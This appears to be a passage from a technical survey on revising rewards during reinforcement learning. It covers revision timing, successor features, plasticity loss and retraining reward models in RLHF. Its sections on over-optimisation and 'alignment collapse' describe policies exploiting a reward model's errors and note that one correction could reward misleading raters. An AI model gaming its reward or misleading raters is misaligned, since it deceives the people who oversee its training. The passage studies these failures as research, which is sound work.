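The expert's last revision doubled the weight on leaving the road from −50 to −100, and completed laps fell from 93.6% to 26.0%. Old labels and lagging value estimates can't explain this, because the agent trained to convergence under the new weights. The same reward also gave very different results across the five seeds. Afonso and colleagues report a mean of 13 completed laps out of 50, with a standard deviation of 21.68, and the only whole numbers that fit both figures are 50, 15, 0, 0 and 0.

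The study's confidence intervals don't reflect this variation. They put the 26% success rate between about 21% and 32%, as though the 250 laps were independent, but all 50 laps with one seed share the same trained driver. Allowing for this, the standard error alone is about 19 points. The changes in the language model's results between rounds 1 and 5 may therefore be partly chance. A single training run is also too little evidence to conclude that a revision helped or hurt.

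Revising the reward between runs makes a bad revision easy to undo. The expert could go back to the agent from round 4, which was still intact. But every revision requires a complete training run, and here each of the two methods needed six. That is reasonable for a racing game agent trained in a simulator, but often not for a large language model or a robot on real streets.

### Letting the learner's progress set the timing

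Training phases can differ in length. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained one language model both to answer questions and to write the rubrics for scoring the answers. Training alternates between the two tasks, so each period of rubric training changes the reward for the next period of answer training.

The program samples eight answers to each question and learns from the differences between their scores. If all eight get the same high score, it learns nothing from that question. The program therefore keeps a running average of the share of questions with high and nearly equal scores. When this average passes a threshold, initially 40%, the program stops training the answers and switches to improving the rubrics, then returns to the answers when the rubrics stop improving. It also adjusts its thresholds to aim for about 25 training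 steps on answers and 12 on rubrics, though actual lengths vary. The average answering phase shortened from 27.0 steps in the first half of training to 21.4 in the second, as the answers reached the limits of each rubric sooner.

This schedule averaged 73.0 points across eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for phases of fixed length and 71.4 for phases of random length. Varying the phase length evidently helped only when it followed the learner's progress. Shorter targets, of 10 and 5 steps, also reduced the average to 71.4, although nearly half of that drop came from a single benchmark. These differences are small, and Chen and colleagues don't report how much the averages vary between repeated runs.

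Other work on language models has found that timing matters little. *EvoLM* (2026), which also alternates between answers and rubrics, reports that changing how often it alternates moved the final results by only 1–2 points. *SkillRubric* (2026), which revises both an agent's guidance and its scoring criteria, found that every interval it tested was better than never revising, but suggests that waiting 20 training steps may delay needed corrections.

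The contrast with Simple Spread probably has a lot to do with how much old reward information each learner stores. Chen and colleagues compare each answer with others scored under the same rubric. Their method keeps no large store of old scores and uses no network to predict future reward, so little becomes outdated when the rubric changes. The model's behavior still has to change, but its training signal reflects the new rubric almost immediately. A value-based learner with a large buffer has many more old rewards and predictions to replace.

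### Whether to switch suddenly or gradually

Keddouri and colleagues suggest that smoothing may act as a gentle curriculum, with the potential always moving slowly towards what the operator wants. Their results don't much support this. The advantage over phases wasn't significant, and a revision that is almost complete after 21 episodes is practically sudden for a learner with a 5,000-episode buffer. Spreading a revision over 5,000 episodes would require an α of about 0.0009, but the smallest value they tried was 0.01.

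In a simple model, revising the reward gradually reduces the learner's largest error but not its total error. Suppose a learner closes 0.1% of the gap between its estimate and the correct value in each episode, and a revision raises the correct value by 1. If the operator makes the change all at once, the gap starts at 1 and then shrinks, adding up to 1/0.001 = 1,000 over all later episodes. If the operator spreads the change evenly over 5,000 episodes, the gap never exceeds about 0.2, but it lasts much longer and also adds up to 1,000.

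So a gradual change makes the error smaller but longer-lasting. Another drawback is that the learner spends 5,000 episodes following a reward that isn't yet the one the operator wants. Measured against the final reward, the total gap is 1,000 after a sudden switch and 3,500 after a gradual one.

A gradual change is therefore worthwhile only if large errors do disproportionate harm. This could happen if a sudden switch ruins a policy that then takes a long time to rebuild, as may have happened in the extra training on Simple Spread. If the learner recovers quickly, or if the old reward is causing real damage, it is better to switch at once. A sudden switch also requires relabelling the buffer only once, whereas a reward that changes every episode would require constant relabelling.

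### Choosing an interval

The following untested procedure uses these considerations to estimate roughly how long to keep each version of a reward. The example uses the settings from Simple Spread: a 5,000-episode buffer, a target network refreshed every 200 episodes, episodes of 25 steps and a run of 100,000 episodes.

1. **Remove changes that nobody intended.** If a language model sets the weights, ask it once per instruction and store the answer. Count only deliberate changes as revisions.

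2. **Work out how long old labels will last.** With uniform sampling and no relabelling, this is the length of the buffer, or 5,000 episodes. If the team relabels everything at once, it is zero.

3. **Estimate the relearning time.** At about one step per refresh, a correction needs roughly 25 × 200 = 5,000 episodes to reach the start of an episode. It could take longer if the rewards are noisy. A short trial with a copy of the learner would give a better figure.

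4. **Add the two times to get the settling time, and multiply by three.** Adding them is cautious, because some relearning happens while old labels are still leaving the buffer. The settling time is 10,000 episodes without relabelling and 5,000 with it. Multiplying by three leaves the learner settled for about two-thirds of each phase. This gives a minimum interval of 30,000 episodes without relabelling, or 15,000 with it. The factor of three is a judgement, and a team that can tolerate more disruption could use two.

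5. **Compare this with how urgently the reward needs revising.** Suppose each revision costs c successful episodes while the learner settles, and an unrevised reward gets steadily worse, costing an extra d successes per episode with each episode that passes. With an interval of I episodes, the average loss per episode is

   dI/2 + c/I

   which is smallest when I = √(2c/d). Use this interval or the minimum from the previous step, whichever is longer.

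6. **Leave enough time at the end.** The last revision should come at least one full interval before training stops, or the team will end up with a policy that has only partly adapted.

Urgency affects the best interval between revisions. Suppose a revision lowers success by 10 percentage points on average while the learner settles. Without relabelling, c is 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000. If keeping the old reward would lower success by one percentage point after 10,000 episodes, d is 0.01/10,000, or one millionth. The best interval is then about 45,000 episodes, which leaves room for one revision, near the middle of the run.

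If the reward goes out of date ten times as fast, the formula gives about 14,000 episodes, which is less than the 30,000-episode minimum. The team would do better to relabel the buffer than to revise sooner without relabelling. Relabelling halves the settling time, which lowers c to 500 and the minimum to 15,000. The formula then gives 10,000, which is still below the minimum, so the team should use 15,000. That allows five revisions, which divide training into six phases of nearly 17,000 episodes each.

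In a simulator, successes lost during training may not matter. The team can then ignore the formula and make sure the robot trains long enough on the final version of the reward. On real streets, a fault can be too serious to wait for the next phase. If the robot is endangering pedestrians, the operator should block the courtyard route immediately and revise the reward afterwards, because a new reward won't change the robot's behavior until the robot has learned from it.

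For a learner with no replay buffer and no value estimates, both times in the settling calculation are close to zero, so the minimum interval is too. This fits the small effect of timing in *EvoLM*. It fits less well with the foraging results, where agents did fine with revisions every episode. The minimum interval may therefore be too cautious for tasks in which shaping provides nearly all the guidance.

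Keddouri and colleagues propose revising the unsmoothed weights every 1,000 to 5,000 episodes and repeating the comparison with buffers of different sizes, which would be a good test of the procedure. If the procedure is right, success in Simple Spread should keep improving as the interval grows past 10,000 episodes, and a smaller buffer should make shorter intervals safe. If revising every 1,000 episodes does no harm with the full buffer, the wait that the procedure recommends is far too long.

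## Building a learner that needs less relearning

Much of the time between reward revisions is spent waiting for value estimates to adjust. A value estimate combines a prediction of what will happen with the reward the operator gives for it, and a revision changes only the reward. A learner that learns the two separately can reuse most of what it knows after a revision.

### Predicting events instead of rewards

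Suppose the reward for each step is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable facts about that step:

r = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

For the robot, φ₁ could be 1 when it delivers a parcel and φ₂ could be 1 when it has a near miss, where each is 0 otherwise. The weights w set how much each event is worth.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) work out what this means for values in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. Let φ(0), φ(1) and so on be the features at successive steps, and let E be the average over everything that might happen after the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum:

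Q(s, a) = E[w·φ(0) + γw·φ(1) + γ²w·φ(2) + …] = w·E[φ(0) + γφ(1) + γ²φ(2) + …] = w·ψ(s, a)

Each entry of ψ is a successor feature, the expected discounted sum of one feature. It works like a value estimate with that feature in place of the reward, so the learner can learn ψ by ordinary bootstrapping.

Suppose one action has ψ = (4, 1) and another has ψ = (1, 5). With w = (1, 0), their values are 4 and 1, so the learner picks the first. If the operator changes w to (0, 1), the values become 1 and 5, and the learner switches to the second at once, with no new experience. In general, the learner picks the second action when the second weight is more than three-quarters of the first.

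At the depot gate, the courtyard route has ψ = (0.86, 0.93), because the robot delivers one parcel after 15 steps and has one near miss after seven. The service road has ψ = (0.84, 0). When the operator introduces the penalty of 0.1, w changes from (1, 0) to (1, −0.1), and the value of the courtyard route falls to 0.77. This robot can compute the new value with a single multiplication, while the bootstrapping robot needed eight trips to learn it. But it must already have been predicting near misses before the operator introduced the penalty.

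### The predictions belong to a policy

Changing w gives the old policy's value under the new reward immediately, but it doesn't give the best policy, because ψ describes what happens if the robot takes an action and then follows the policy that produced ψ. Suppose the robot could avoid the near miss by waiting for one step in the courtyard. It would deliver the parcel after 16 steps, for a value of 0.85, which is higher than the service road's. But the stored ψ for the courtyard is based on crossing without waiting. The robot therefore takes the service road, and it won't discover the better route until it explores and learns the successor features of a new policy.

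*Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) raised one of three reward weights from 0.2 to 1.0, which changed a player's highest-valued action from moving backward and right to moving forward and right. Because the successor features stayed fixed, the paper calls this a sensitivity analysis and not a new estimate of the values.

Barreto and colleagues reduce the problem by storing several policies, each with its own ψ. When the weights change, the learner uses the new weights to compute each action's value under every stored policy, then takes the action with the highest value. They call this generalised policy improvement. If the robot had once trained under a heavy penalty and stored the patient policy, with ψ = (0.85, 0) for the courtyard, it would now enter the courtyard and wait.

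If the stored values are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state. It can be better than all of them, because it can follow different policies in different places. If the values contain errors of up to ε, the guarantee weakens to

Q(combined policy) ≥ best stored Q − 2ε / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the last term is 200ε, so an error of 0.01 allows a shortfall of 2, more than twice the value of a delivery. A second theorem bounds how far the combined policy can fall short of the best possible policy for the new weights. This bound also grows with the distance from the new weights to the nearest weights for which the learner has stored a policy. A team can therefore save memory by storing a new policy only when its weights are far from those of every stored policy.

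The bounds are loose, but the method did well in a test where the rewards changed often. An agent had to cross four rooms to reach a goal, picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones on the way. The rewards for three classes of object changed at random every 20,000 steps, 250 times in all. Barreto and colleagues compared their method, which uses successor features, with ordinary Q-learning and with an existing method for reusing old policies. The existing method roughly doubled the average return of Q-learning, and successor features more than doubled the return of the existing method. In a second test, a simulated arm trained on four target positions also improved at reaching eight others it had never trained on.

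### Giving the network the weights

A team can also feed the reward weights into the value network as an extra input. A single network then learns how values depend on the weights, so the team doesn't need a library of policies. Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that drives a cart to mine two kinds of ore. The weights are the ore prices and the cost of fuel, and the best policy takes one of seven forms, depending on the weights.

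They changed the weights either suddenly, every 50,000 steps, or gradually, moving to a new random target over ten episodes. They also compared an ordinary replay buffer with one that keeps a second store of trips with varied outcomes, since the learner can learn little about one ore from a buffer full of trips for the other. The table gives the average regret per episode (lower is better) over the last 250,000 steps, from ten runs.

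| Learner | Sudden, ordinary buffer | Sudden, varied buffer | Gradual, ordinary buffer | Gradual, varied buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network without the weights as input | 0.275 | 0.207 | 0.258 | 0.319 |
| Separate networks for different weights | 0.139 | 0.063 | 0.670 | 0.709 |
| Weights as input, trained on current weights | 0.316 | 0.088 | 0.065 | 0.071 |
| Weights as input, trained on current and past weights | 0.184 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.064 |

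Separate networks worked well when each had time to train, but failed badly when the objective weights kept changing. The network that took the weights as input handled both cases if it also trained on past weights or had varied experience. Without either, it did worse after sudden changes than a network that didn't take the weights as input. Abels and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the current weights and forgetting earlier policies.

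Training an agent for other rewards needn't harm its performance on the current one. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) store each component of the reward separately and recompute the total under different weights during training. The agent always acts to maximize its main reward. About half of its updates use that reward, and the rest use the same components with their weights multiplied by random factors between 0.25 and 4. On 23 simulated control tasks, with ten seeds each, this improved performance on the main reward by around 10%. The policy could also adjust to related rewards without more training, which Nauman et al. treat as a secondary benefit.

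However, multiplying the weights doesn't prepare the network for objectives the operator may want to add later. If near misses currently have a weight of zero, every multiple of that weight is also zero, so the network never practises avoiding them. The operator would have to include some non-zero penalties for near misses in the training mix.

### Following a goal that keeps moving

If nobody tells the learner the new weights, it has to estimate them from the rewards it receives. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) do this in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*. A behaviour foundation model is a network that has learned, before anyone specifies a task, a whole family of policies, with one for each possible w. Their method, OpTI-BFM, only has to find the right w:

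1. It fits w to the features and rewards observed so far, by least squares.
2. It works out which other values of w are still plausible.
3. It follows the policy that promises the highest return under any plausible w, so it tries promising behaviour while it is still unsure.

When the reward was fixed, five episodes of 1,000 steps were enough to match a policy chosen with 50,000 labelled samples.

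Rupf and colleagues then gave a simulated two-legged walker a target speed that changed during a single episode of 30,000 steps. The target stayed fixed for roughly the first 10,000 steps, then gradually rose in one test and fell in another. To let the method forget old data, they weighted an observation from k steps ago by ρᵏ. With ρ = 1, which means no forgetting, the walker struggled to follow the target. It followed the target more closely with a smaller ρ, but when ρ was too small, the estimate of w stayed uncertain and the walker could settle into poor behaviour.

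Choosing ρ involves the same compromise as choosing a constant step size. The weights ρᵏ add up to at most 1/(1 − ρ), so ρ = 0.999 gives the equivalent of about 1,000 observations and ρ = 0.9 gives only 10, which is too few to determine a w with 50 entries. The experiment shows the compromise clearly, but it used three training seeds and two artificial drifts, so it doesn't identify a value of ρ that would suit other tasks.

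OpTI-BFM leaves its networks unchanged and only searches among policies it already has. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (Chua, Precup and Richards, 2026) studies a learner that has to keep training as its environment drifts. The learner stores several copies of its successor-feature network in a chain, and the first copy learns from experience. After each update, every copy moves slightly towards its neighbours, with copies further along the chain moving more slowly. The slow copies preserve older knowledge and pull the first copy back towards it.

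They tested the chain in two settings, with five seeds. In the first, an agent walked through four rooms on a slippery floor. The chance that a slip would replace its chosen action rose and fell along a noisy wave. The agent earned +1 for reaching a green box and −1 for a yellow one, then the rewards swapped. It went through this pair of tasks twice. In the second setting, four simulated bodies learned to walk or run while their mass changed every ten episodes.

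The alternatives included resetting the last layer of the network halfway through training, continually resetting little-used units, and protecting weights that were important for earlier learning. In Chua and colleagues' plots, methods that preserved old knowledge did better than methods that reset parts of the network, and the chain of successor features did best overall. But when the drift was small, with the mass varying by only 25% of the largest change the simulator could handle, a chain of ordinary value networks worked best. Successor features did better at 50%, and their advantage was greatest at 100%. Chains of six or nine copies did better than chains of three. On the simulated humanoid, much larger networks without a chain still did worse than the chains.

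This is useful evidence about gradual drift, but only indirect evidence about revising a reward. The floor and the bodies drifted, but the reward changed only in the sudden swaps in the four rooms. This drift makes ψ outdated, so the improvement can't come only from separating events from rewards. The wave also kept returning to earlier conditions, which makes old knowledge more useful than it would be after a permanent change. Chua and colleagues found that the chain still helped when the drift didn't repeat regularly, but they did not test a drifting reward. The chain also doesn't work reliably with the Adam optimiser.

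### When the features leave something out

All of these methods fail if the new goal depends on something the features omit. Suppose the robot's only feature is whether it delivers a parcel, and its successor features are 0.86 for the courtyard and 0.84 for the service road. The courtyard scores higher for any positive weight the operator gives to parcels. If the operator now adds a penalty of 0.1 for each near miss, the robot keeps taking the courtyard and loses about 0.08 per trip. More training won't help, because the robot's predictions about parcels are already correct.

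*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) extends the earlier guarantee to rewards that the features can't express. The bound on the loss includes 2/(1 − γ) times the largest gap between the true reward and the closest available approximation. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues conclude that performance should decline gradually as the gap grows. But for the robot, a gap of 0.1 allows a loss of up to 20 on trips worth less than 1, so the bound gives no practical reassurance. Comparing w·φ with the actual reward at each step is more useful. If the robot's predicted reward is repeatedly 0.1 too high when pedestrians are close, a feature is missing.

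The same paper suggests using reward functions themselves as the features. The team lists rewards it might want one day, such as speed, distance from pedestrians and battery use, and the learner keeps an ordinary value estimate for each. Any weighted sum of these rewards is then available immediately. But every extra reward gives the learner more to predict, and the team still has to think of it in advance.

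Features can also come from the layout of the environment. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) uses features whose expected value at the next step is always a fixed multiple λ of their present value. Their expected discounted sum ψ is then φ(1 + γλ + (γλ)² + …), or φ/(1 − γλ), so the learner doesn't have to learn it. In a small grid, agents with these features kept earning nearly the maximum return as the goal moved, while a standard value learner and one with ordinary successor features did not. But the agents used the values of a policy that moves at random, which may work less well where random moves are dangerous, because a safe route beside a hazard would have a low value.

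Even with the right features, a reward may not be a weighted sum of them. If the operator penalizes only the second near miss on each trip, no fixed weight on near misses gives the right total, and the robot needs a new feature that records whether one has already happened. Changes in the environment also make successor features inaccurate. If builders close half of the courtyard, ψ is wrong even though the reward hasn't changed.

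### When a network loses the ability to learn

Sometimes the learner has good features and correctly labelled experience, but its network has become slow to learn anything new. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, in which new training damages old skills. After a year of using the service road, the robot has forgotten if it can no longer cross the courtyard as it used to, and it has lost plasticity if it takes much longer to learn an unfamiliar route than it would have a year ago. Outdated value estimates are a third problem, which gives the robot a bad starting point but doesn't reduce how fast it learns.

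Several changes inside a network could have this effect. Some units may give almost no output for any input, and in many networks a unit stuck at zero receives no gradient that could make it active again. Weights also tend to grow during training. In a network that normalises its signals, an update of a given size then has less effect, roughly as moving an arrow's tip one metre sideways turns a ten-metre arrow less than a one-metre arrow. In language models, attention heads, which select the earlier words that matter for the next one, may spread their attention almost evenly or fix it on very few words.

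A 2024 *Nature* paper by Dohare and colleagues drew attention to plasticity loss. According to *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026), Dohare and colleagues used artificial tasks built from images and found that plasticity loss tends to appear after long training on changing data, and sooner in smaller networks. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues asked whether the same happens to language models that learn from real text.

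They trained eight models, with 5 million to 314 million parameters, on eight languages in turn. They spent 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) on each language, then repeated the cycle. After each cycle they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell, and discarded the copy. They reset the optimiser at the start of each language, so outdated gradient averages can't explain the results.

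At first, practice on other languages helped most of the models to learn Vietnamese. Eventually it began to hurt all of them. The two smallest models got worse after the first cycle, while the 83-million-parameter model started to get worse only after the seventh. For a model with P parameters, the fitted formula for when the decline begins is

number of language periods = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

Doubling the size of the model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion parameters, and after about 9 trillion for one with seven billion. These are long extrapolations, but they fit results that Springer and colleagues published in 2025. Their billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of initial training, while their seven-billion-parameter models showed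 no consistent decline by that point.

A model can lose plasticity even when its task stays the same. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained three small models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and these lost plasticity too. After 475 billion tokens of the mixture, the 27-million-parameter model was worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at its first test. When the languages alternated, this happened after 320 billion tokens. Keeping the reward fixed may therefore delay plasticity loss but won't necessarily prevent it.

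The cause is still uncertain. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became almost inactive. But in the 12-million-parameter model, learning kept getting worse even though the share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle. Weight size and attention patterns didn't consistently track the decline either.

These experiments measured how well models learn to predict text, and none of them involved a reward. They make it plausible that a heavily trained language model would adapt more slowly to a revised reward, but nobody has shown this directly. The result on fine-tuning is the closest evidence, because teams usually start reinforcement learning with a model that has had long initial training.

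The available remedies target different suspected causes:

- **Resets** replace part or all of the network with random weights. An off-policy learner can then relearn from its replay buffer, but it performs worse in the meantime.
- **Regularisation** keeps the weights small, usually by shrinking them slightly at every update. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite 2026 work by Han and colleagues in which stronger shrinkage improved plasticity, although the models did worse in initial training. Their own models lost plasticity despite a standard amount of it.
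- **Reviving unused units** resets only units that contribute little. Continual backpropagation, from Dohare and colleagues, does this throughout training and disturbs less of what the network knows.

None of these methods is a safe default. Chua and colleagues found that resetting the last layer and reviving unused units both did worse than preserving old knowledge. However, they did not measure plasticity directly, so their networks may not have lost much of it. Huang and colleagues used a partial reset that mixed old and random weights, which helped the simulated humanoid but hurt the robot hand.

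It is therefore worth checking for plasticity loss before treating it. The operator could save a copy of the robot's network every month, train each copy on the same new task with the same data and number of updates, and then discard the trained copies. If the later copies learn more slowly, a reset or stronger regularisation is worth trying. The task should be one that none of the copies has practised, such as predicting how long a lift will take to arrive. If the operator used the revised reward instead, a later copy might do worse only because its predictions about the old reward were more firmly established.

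## When to retrain a learned reward model

A learned reward model can become less reliable during training even if nobody changes it. The team fitted it to comparisons between an early policy's outputs, but training moves the policy towards outputs that nobody has compared, as happened with the endless rallies in Pong.

### Why a frozen model gets worse

Suppose customers like the robot's messages best at 80 words, and the quality of a message of L words is L(160 − L)/6,400. This is 1 at 80 words and falls to 0 at 160. The early policy writes messages of 20 to 60 words, and the reward model can only add a fixed amount per word. Longer messages are better within that range, so the best fit adds 0.0125 per word. A policy trained on this reward keeps lengthening its messages. At 150 words, the model's score is about 2.1, but the true quality is only 0.23.

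Labelling more short messages would make the figure of 0.0125 more precise, but not negative. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) prove a general version of this in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. As the number of comparisons from the starting policy grows without limit, the fitted reward model approaches the best available model of people's preferences over that policy's outputs. If no available model matches those preferences on all outputs, the best one for early outputs generally isn't the best for later ones. Training against a frozen reward model can therefore miss the best policy, however many early outputs people compare.

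This is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by letting a large reward model stand in for people and training smaller ones on its choices. They tracked how far the policy had moved using the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old over the new policy's outputs. Let d be the square root of this divergence. When a program generates several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, the large model's score changes by roughly

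d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and has disappeared by twice that distance. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied a different task in which a frozen reward model lost accuracy. They trained a language model to compare two answers, write a critique and pick the better answer. Existing models often pick correctly for bad reasons, so the researchers also rewarded critiques that made the same main points as a human one. Few datasets contain human critiques, so they trained a reward model to predict this part of the reward when a human critique was missing. The reward model's accuracy gradually declined during training when they froze it, but it stayed accurate when they updated it at every step, and the finished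 policy did better.

The researchers needed no new human labels for these updates, because a human critique describes two fixed answers and a program can compare it with any number of new machine critiques. The weak point is that they measured accuracy by agreement with another language model's judgments. That model had matched the researchers' own labels in 45 of 49 cases.

### Retraining in rounds

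The obvious remedy is to have people compare the current policy's outputs, refit the reward model and continue training. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described doing this about once a week. Meta's Llama 2 team (2023) also collected weekly comparisons of its latest models' outputs, gathering more than a million in total.

Refitting on new comparisons alone can overcorrect. Suppose the robot's messages now run from 100 to 140 words. In that range shorter messages are better, so the new fit subtracts 0.0125 per word. If the round lasts long enough, the policy shortens its messages below 80 words, back to their original length. Pooling equal numbers of old and new comparisons prevents this, but the best-fitting straight line is flat, so it gives the policy no signal about length. The team needs both the old comparisons and a reward model that can represent a peak.

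A refit can also change the spread of the scores. RLHF usually penalizes the policy for KL divergence from a reference policy. If the new scores are twice as spread out, the same penalty restrains the policy half as much. Rescaling the scores after each refit, as Christiano and colleagues did, avoids this.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi studied repeated rounds of RLHF using AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences. They varied how comparisons carry over between rounds, which reward model the policy trains against and which policy each round starts from. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models came closer to the simulated preferences, though the improvements got smaller. Starting each round from the original policy was robust but limited how far the policy could improve. With other starting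 points, later rounds often failed to undo early over-optimisation. This is a reason to keep a copy of the original policy, even if a team normally continues from the latest one.

Human comparisons are expensive, so Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, instead assumed that training improves the policy's answers. For each prompt, they paired an answer from before training with one from after, labelled the later answer as better, and retrained the reward model on these pairs. They dropped pairs in which the old reward model scored the earlier answer much higher. They also used the old reward model to choose among saved versions of the policy, based on how often each version's answers scored higher than the previous policy's.

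The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges answers to 805 instructions, its win rate, corrected for answer length, rose from 23.1% to 54.1%. Three rounds of a similar method that did not retrain the reward model reached 47.2%. The retrained reward model also improved on a separate test of reward models.

This is encouraging, but they retrained the reward model only once, and the labels are circular because they assume that training has really improved the policy. Once the policy has begun to exploit the reward model, the labels favour the exploit. In the example, they would rank 150-word messages above 60-word ones. The filter wouldn't remove these pairs, because the old reward model also scores the longer messages higher. A team using this method still needs some human judgements to decide when to stop.

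### How the policy shapes its next reward model

The team decides when to retrain, but the policy produces the outputs that people judge. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, work out what standard training leaves out as a result:

1. A policy with parameters θ produces outputs.
2. People judge them, and the team fits the reward model to these judgements. The fitted parameters, φ*(θ), depend on what the policy produced.
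3. The policy's objective after the refit is F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)), where J is its average reward minus the KL penalty.
4. A small change in θ affects this objective in two ways. It changes the outputs that the reward model scores, and it changes the reward model itself:

   dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ)

Standard training uses only ∂J/∂θ, which treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues show that including the missing term is equivalent to adjusting the reward for each output by the amount that training on that output would raise or lower the reward model's average score for the policy's outputs.

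This can help even though it encourages the policy to raise its own future scores. Suppose the reward model minimises its squared error on honest ratings and can add a constant to every score. After each refit, its average score for the policy's outputs must equal their average rating, because otherwise changing the constant would reduce the error. The policy's objective is then the average human rating minus the KL penalty. A policy that ignores the refit can benefit until then from outputs that the reward model overrates, but taking the refit into account removes that benefit. However, if outputs can mislead the raters, the missing term rewards misleading them.

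Without the missing term, the policy can exploit the reward model's errors, and retraining on the resulting outputs can reinforce those errors. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse. Honest labels should normally correct the errors, so collapse needs some further cause. One possible cause is a reward model too simple to represent the true preferences, as with the straight line for message length, since collapse was particularly likely with such models in their small simulation. A larger reward model could make standard retraining work substantially better, so it makes sense to try one before adding a new term to the training objective.

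### Correcting for the next refit

Their remedy is called foresighted policy optimisation. Calculating the missing term exactly would require inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the reward model. They therefore consider only how training on an output would change that output's own score. For a reward model fitted by squared error, this gives

corrected reward = r − c × s × (r − U)

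where r is the present score, U is the true quality, s measures how easily training changes the score, and c sets the strength of the correction. Suppose message A scores 7 but deserves 4, and message B scores 6 and deserves 6. With c × s = 0.5, A falls to 5.5 and B stays at 6, so B now has the higher reward.

The formula can also be written as (1 − cs)r + csU, which replaces part of the learned score r with the true score U. A team that knew U for every output wouldn't need a reward model, so Gauthier and colleagues also offer a version that estimates the error from the last two reward models. If the latest refit lowered an output's score from 8 to 7, this version lowers it further, on the assumption that the refit moved the score in the right direction but not far enough.

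The first test used the version with U. Actions were points in ten dimensions, and true quality had a single sharp peak. The reward model had two layers of 32 units and trained on the latest 50 samples, five of them new each time. Over 4,000 rounds, the standard policy approached the peak and then drifted away, while the corrected policy converged to it.

They then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about one billion parameters, for 500 rounds. In each round, the policy wrote eight answers to a prompt, the program selected the one with the highest reward, and the policy trained on that answer. A frozen model of the same size stood in for people. Another language model compared the finished policies on 817 questions that test truthfulness:

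| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with true preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction from the last two reward models, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Correction with true preferences, against correction from the last two reward models | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2% result is weak evidence about foresight, because this version also used the stand-in's preferences to choose among the eight answers, whereas standard training used them only to fit the reward model. The comparison in the second row is fairer, but the advantage is small. The win rate falls to 52.5% when each tie counts as half a win. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Neither test accounts for differences between training runs.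 The main comparison also includes no frozen reward model, so it doesn't show whether standard retraining had collapsed in the language model.

### Updating the reward model continually

If a program can label every output, the team can update the reward model at every step. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, did this for mathematics problems, with an automatic check of each final answer. Their reward model is implicit, meaning that it is itself a language model and its score comes from the probabilities it gives to a text:

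score = β × log(probability under the reward model / probability under a reference model)

The score is a sum over tokens, so the reward model can also score an unfinished solution. Gao and colleagues trained these partial scores to indicate whether the solution would end in a correct answer. The right partial score depends on the policy that will finish the solution. A half-written proof should score higher once the policy has learned to complete such proofs, so a frozen reward model goes out of date even though the standard of correctness never changes.

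Frequent updates introduce a different problem, because the labels for a prompt are often nearly all the same. If seven of eight answers are correct, a reward model can reduce its error a lot by rating everything highly, without learning what distinguishes the wrong answer. Gao and colleagues use two corrections:

- **Weighting.** If a fraction μ of the answers is correct, each correct answer gets a weight of 1 − μ and each wrong one gets μ. Here the seven correct answers get 1/8 each and the wrong one gets 7/8, so the two groups have equal total weight.
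- **A shifted starting point.** The program adds log(μ/(1 − μ)), or about 1.95 here, to the reward model's score before comparing it with the label. The prompt's average success is then already accounted for, and the reward model only has to learn how answers differ from that average.

If the reward model starts with a score of zero and we ignore the researchers' safety margin, either correction alone gives the single wrong answer as much influence on the update as the seven correct answers combined. Using both corrections gives the wrong answer seven times as much influence as the correct ones combined, so the update favours the rarer result instead of balancing the two.

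Gao and colleagues compared five versions on Llama-3.2-1B. With naive updating, which used neither correction, the reward model's accuracy quickly fell to near chance and the policy did worse than with a frozen reward model. Either correction alone stabilised training and improved the results, and using both worked best. They show the results as training curves, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

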